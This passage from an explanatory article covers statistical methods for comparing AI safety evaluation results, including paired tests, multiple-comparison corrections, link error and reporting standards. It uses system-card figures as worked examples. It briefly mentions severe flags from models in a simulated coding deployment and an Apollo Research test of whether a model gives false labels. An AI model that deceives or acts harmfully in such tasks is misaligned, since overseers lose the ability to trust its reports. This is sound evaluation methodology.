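If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 1.8-point improvement has a standard error of 0.90 points. The improvement is therefore 2.0 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

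McNemar's test uses only the 34 items on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

(26 − 8) / √(26 + 8) = 3.1

An exact version of the test gives a probability of about 0.003 for a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 in 34 coin tosses. The paired comparison also reduces the standard error to 0.58 points, because the 30 items that both models fail no longer add noise. Pairing would not help if the models shared only two failures, which is about the number expected by chance.

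OpenAI used the exact test in the GPT-5.5 Instant card to compare the model with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight categories of disallowed content. It found significant changes in two, gore and sexual content. OpenAI doesn't give the number of items in each category, but all four models' gore scores fit a test of 128 items, on which GPT-5.3 Instant would have failed 17 and GPT-5.5 Instant 38. The p-value would be about 0.006 if the two models had no failures in common and lower if they shared some, so the gore result is significant at the 5% level either way.

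The extremism scores fit a test of 53 items. GPT-5.3 Instant passed all of them and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, so the failure rate rose from 0% to 5.7%. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so three failures are weak evidence of a real change. But OpenAI calls the two models "comparable" in every category without a significant change, which is too strong a claim for so small a test, because even five new failures, a rate of 9.4%, would not have been significant.

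Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI infers that models don't differ in gender bias because their confidence intervals overlap. That rule misses real differences. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 points apart, but a difference of 2.8 points is significant. All the models answered the same prompts, so a paired test would probably be even more sensitive.

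### Gains and losses behind a small average change

The 26 and the 8 are also worth publishing because a model can improve on average and still fail many items that its predecessor passed. Those failures matter to anyone who built a product around the old model.

Cacioli measured this with the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in clinical psychology in 1991 to judge whether a patient had changed by more than the error of the measurement. The index for an item is

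(new pass rate − old pass rate) / standard error of the difference

and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli gave two pairs of small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and had each model answer every question ten times.

From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%. Scores rose on 306 questions (15.3%) and fell on 254 (12.7%). Performance improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points, again with many changes in both directions. The Llama counts are inconsistent because they show 426 questions with changed scores in the full set but 591 in a subset of it.

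The index was too lenient for some questions. Because Cacioli used one standard error for each pair of models, a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable for Qwen. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time. Still, the median change among the flagged Qwen questions was nine answers in ten, which chance rarely produces.

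Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that 254 losses were within the range chance could produce. Randomly dividing 560 changed questions between gains and losses would give almost exactly that range, so the shuffle seems to test whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the answers changed. The models were small and took a knowledge test, so the rates may not apply to alignment items.

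### Many categories at once

Testing more categories produces more false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For eight categories, that gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625. OpenAI doesn't mention any correction, but its gore result would still be significant at this stricter threshold if the two models had even one failure in common.

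Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict when an audit scores several dozen behaviours. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05k/m, and calls the first k results significant.

Testing every category separately can also hide a general decline. GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories. With the categories weighted equally, the failure rate rose from 9.9% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 14.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, which is more worrying than two starred rows indicate. In the two-category example, neither the fall on ordinary requests nor the fall on agent tasks is significant alone, but the fall in the standardized rate under the old mix, which combines them,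 is significant. The evaluator should choose one standardized rate as the main result before seeing the data, and use the category tests to find where the change came from.

### Rare failures

Severe failures are so rare that their counts, rather than the size of the test, determine the precision. In the simulated coding deployment, OpenAI found 34 severe flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two counts are independent, the difference in standard errors is

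(73 − 34) / √(73 + 34) = 3.8

which chance would rarely produce. The size of the improvement is less certain. A 95% interval for Astra's reduction in severe flags runs from 30% to 69%.

Both models attempted the same 54,218 tasks, so paired data would allow McNemar's test. Tasks flagged for both models would then drop out of the sum under the square root, but the difference would still be 39. If 20 tasks were flagged for both, the difference would be 4.8 standard errors, so treating the counts as independent is cautious in this respect.

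Clustering would have the opposite effect and increase the variance. Many of the tasks may come from the same projects or employees, and one awkward setup could produce several flags. The difference would lose its statistical significance only if clustering multiplied the variance by about 3.7. OpenAI could settle both questions by publishing the number of tasks flagged for both models and the number of projects involved.

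A model with no failures in n independent trials may still have a nonzero failure rate, with an upper 95% limit of about 3/n. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, so the limit for each is about one in 18,000. OpenAI also reports that Apollo Research found no false labels in 20,000 runs of a task in which the prompt explained the harm that errors would do. The formula gives a limit of 0.015% for that task, but the runs provide almost no evidence about different scenarios.

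### Link error

If the comparison uses link models or anchor items, a different choice of links would have given a different answer. Educational testers call the resulting uncertainty "link error". It matters in PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, because successive rounds share only some of their questions. Monseur and Berezner describe it as a third component of the error in PISA trends. Shared questions don't always keep their relative difficulty, as NAEP's acid-rain question showed, so the link depends on which ones the testers use.

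The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA survey, originally set the average score at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. Between 2022 and 2025, average reading scores fell by about 14 points and mathematics scores by 9, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Suppose each round's average had a sampling error of 0.5 points and the link between rounds had an error of 3. The combined error would be √(0.5² + 0.5² + 3²) = 3.1 points, so the fall in mathematics would be 2.9 standard errors. Testing more students would hardly reduce the combined error, because nearly all of it comes from the link.

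An evaluator can estimate link error from how much the changes in difficulty vary across the links. In the earlier example, the three link models' failure rates rose by factors of 1.46, 1.20 and 1.30 between the old and new test sets. The logarithms of these factors have a standard deviation of 0.099, and dividing by √3 gives a link error of 0.057, or about 6%. With only three models, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. A score of 3% on the new set therefore converts to 2.3% on the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 2.9%, even if every measured rate is exact. The same calculation works for anchor items, using each item's shift in difficulty.

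Link errors accumulate along a chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error after five links is √5, or about 2.2 points. A 3-point improvement over five rounds would then be about 1.3 standard errors. The total error grows faster if the link errors tend to have the same sign, and could reach 5 points if they were all identical. Two models tested on the same set need no link, so this error does not affect the comparison between them.

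### What to report

A report of an adjusted change should let readers check the adjustment and redo it with a different mix. A report for the two-category example could look like the one below, which uses invented version names, one response per item, and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Entry | Old test's mix (80/20) | New test's mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized rates | 5.6% → 3.8% | 11.0% → 8.0% |
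| Standardized change, in points | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.2) | −3.0 (−6.2 to +0.2) |
| Mix effect, in points | +4.2 (+3.2 to +5.2) | +5.4 (+3.7 to +7.1) |

| Entry | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Crude rate | 56/1,000 (5.6%) | 80/1,000 (8.0%) |
| Ordinary requests | 16/800 (2.0%) | 5/500 (1.0%) |
| Agent tasks | 40/200 (20.0%) | 75/500 (15.0%) |
| Model version | March release | September release |
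| Policy, grader and test software | Policy 2, grader 5, software 3-A | Same |
| Link models | None | None |
| Errors included | Sampling of items and responses | Same |
| Errors not included | Grader mistakes, clustering | Same |
| Not tested | Computer use, languages other than English | Same |

The crude change is +2.4 points (+0.3 to +4.5). In each column of the first table, the standardized change and the mix effect add up to +2.4 points. The columns differ because the first uses the new model's category rates to calculate the mix effect and the second uses the old model's.

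If the evaluator named the old mix in advance as the standard, the summary could read: "On the old test's mix, failures fell by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.4). The crude rate rose because the new test contains more agent tasks." Rerunning one model on the other's items would add the paired counts and probably narrow the interval.

The counts take up little space, and readers can calculate most of the other figures from them. The software version is just as necessary. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model through three common evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 points on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. The packages scored different things; for example, one compared the probabilities of the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters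 A to D. Two reports that name only "TruthfulQA" may therefore describe different measurements.

### How current reports compare

Few published results come close to this standard. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with them. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the sampling temperature or maximum response length. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the study looked for. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the study's automated system doesn't collect.

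Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Reuel and colleagues apply that 5% threshold regardless of test size, so some of the disagreements could be due to chance.

Even a developer's own series of scores can change in method without an obvious break. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. It averaged over 5 attempts for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks. The number of attempts mainly affects the noise, but leaving out tasks can bias the score. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on all 500.

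Item counts became a public issue after GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that Astra's hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model checkpoint, the test software and the run.

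Anka Reuel, who also led the Evaluation Cards project, and Mike Hardy, another Stanford researcher, told Forlini that the Astra system card gave "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't judge OpenAI's explanation. On two separate samples of 200 responses each, 4.2% and 2% would be 1.3 standard errors apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On samples of 5,000, they would be more than 6 standard errors apart, so something about the measurement must have changed.

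The criticism applies only to that benchmark. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives the number of tasks and flags for the simulated coding deployment, and 95% intervals for the fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The GPT-5.5 Instant card also reports category rates and paired tests without the item counts behind them. Readers could check every test in that table if it also gave, for each category, the number of items, the number that only the old model failed, and the number that only the new model failed.
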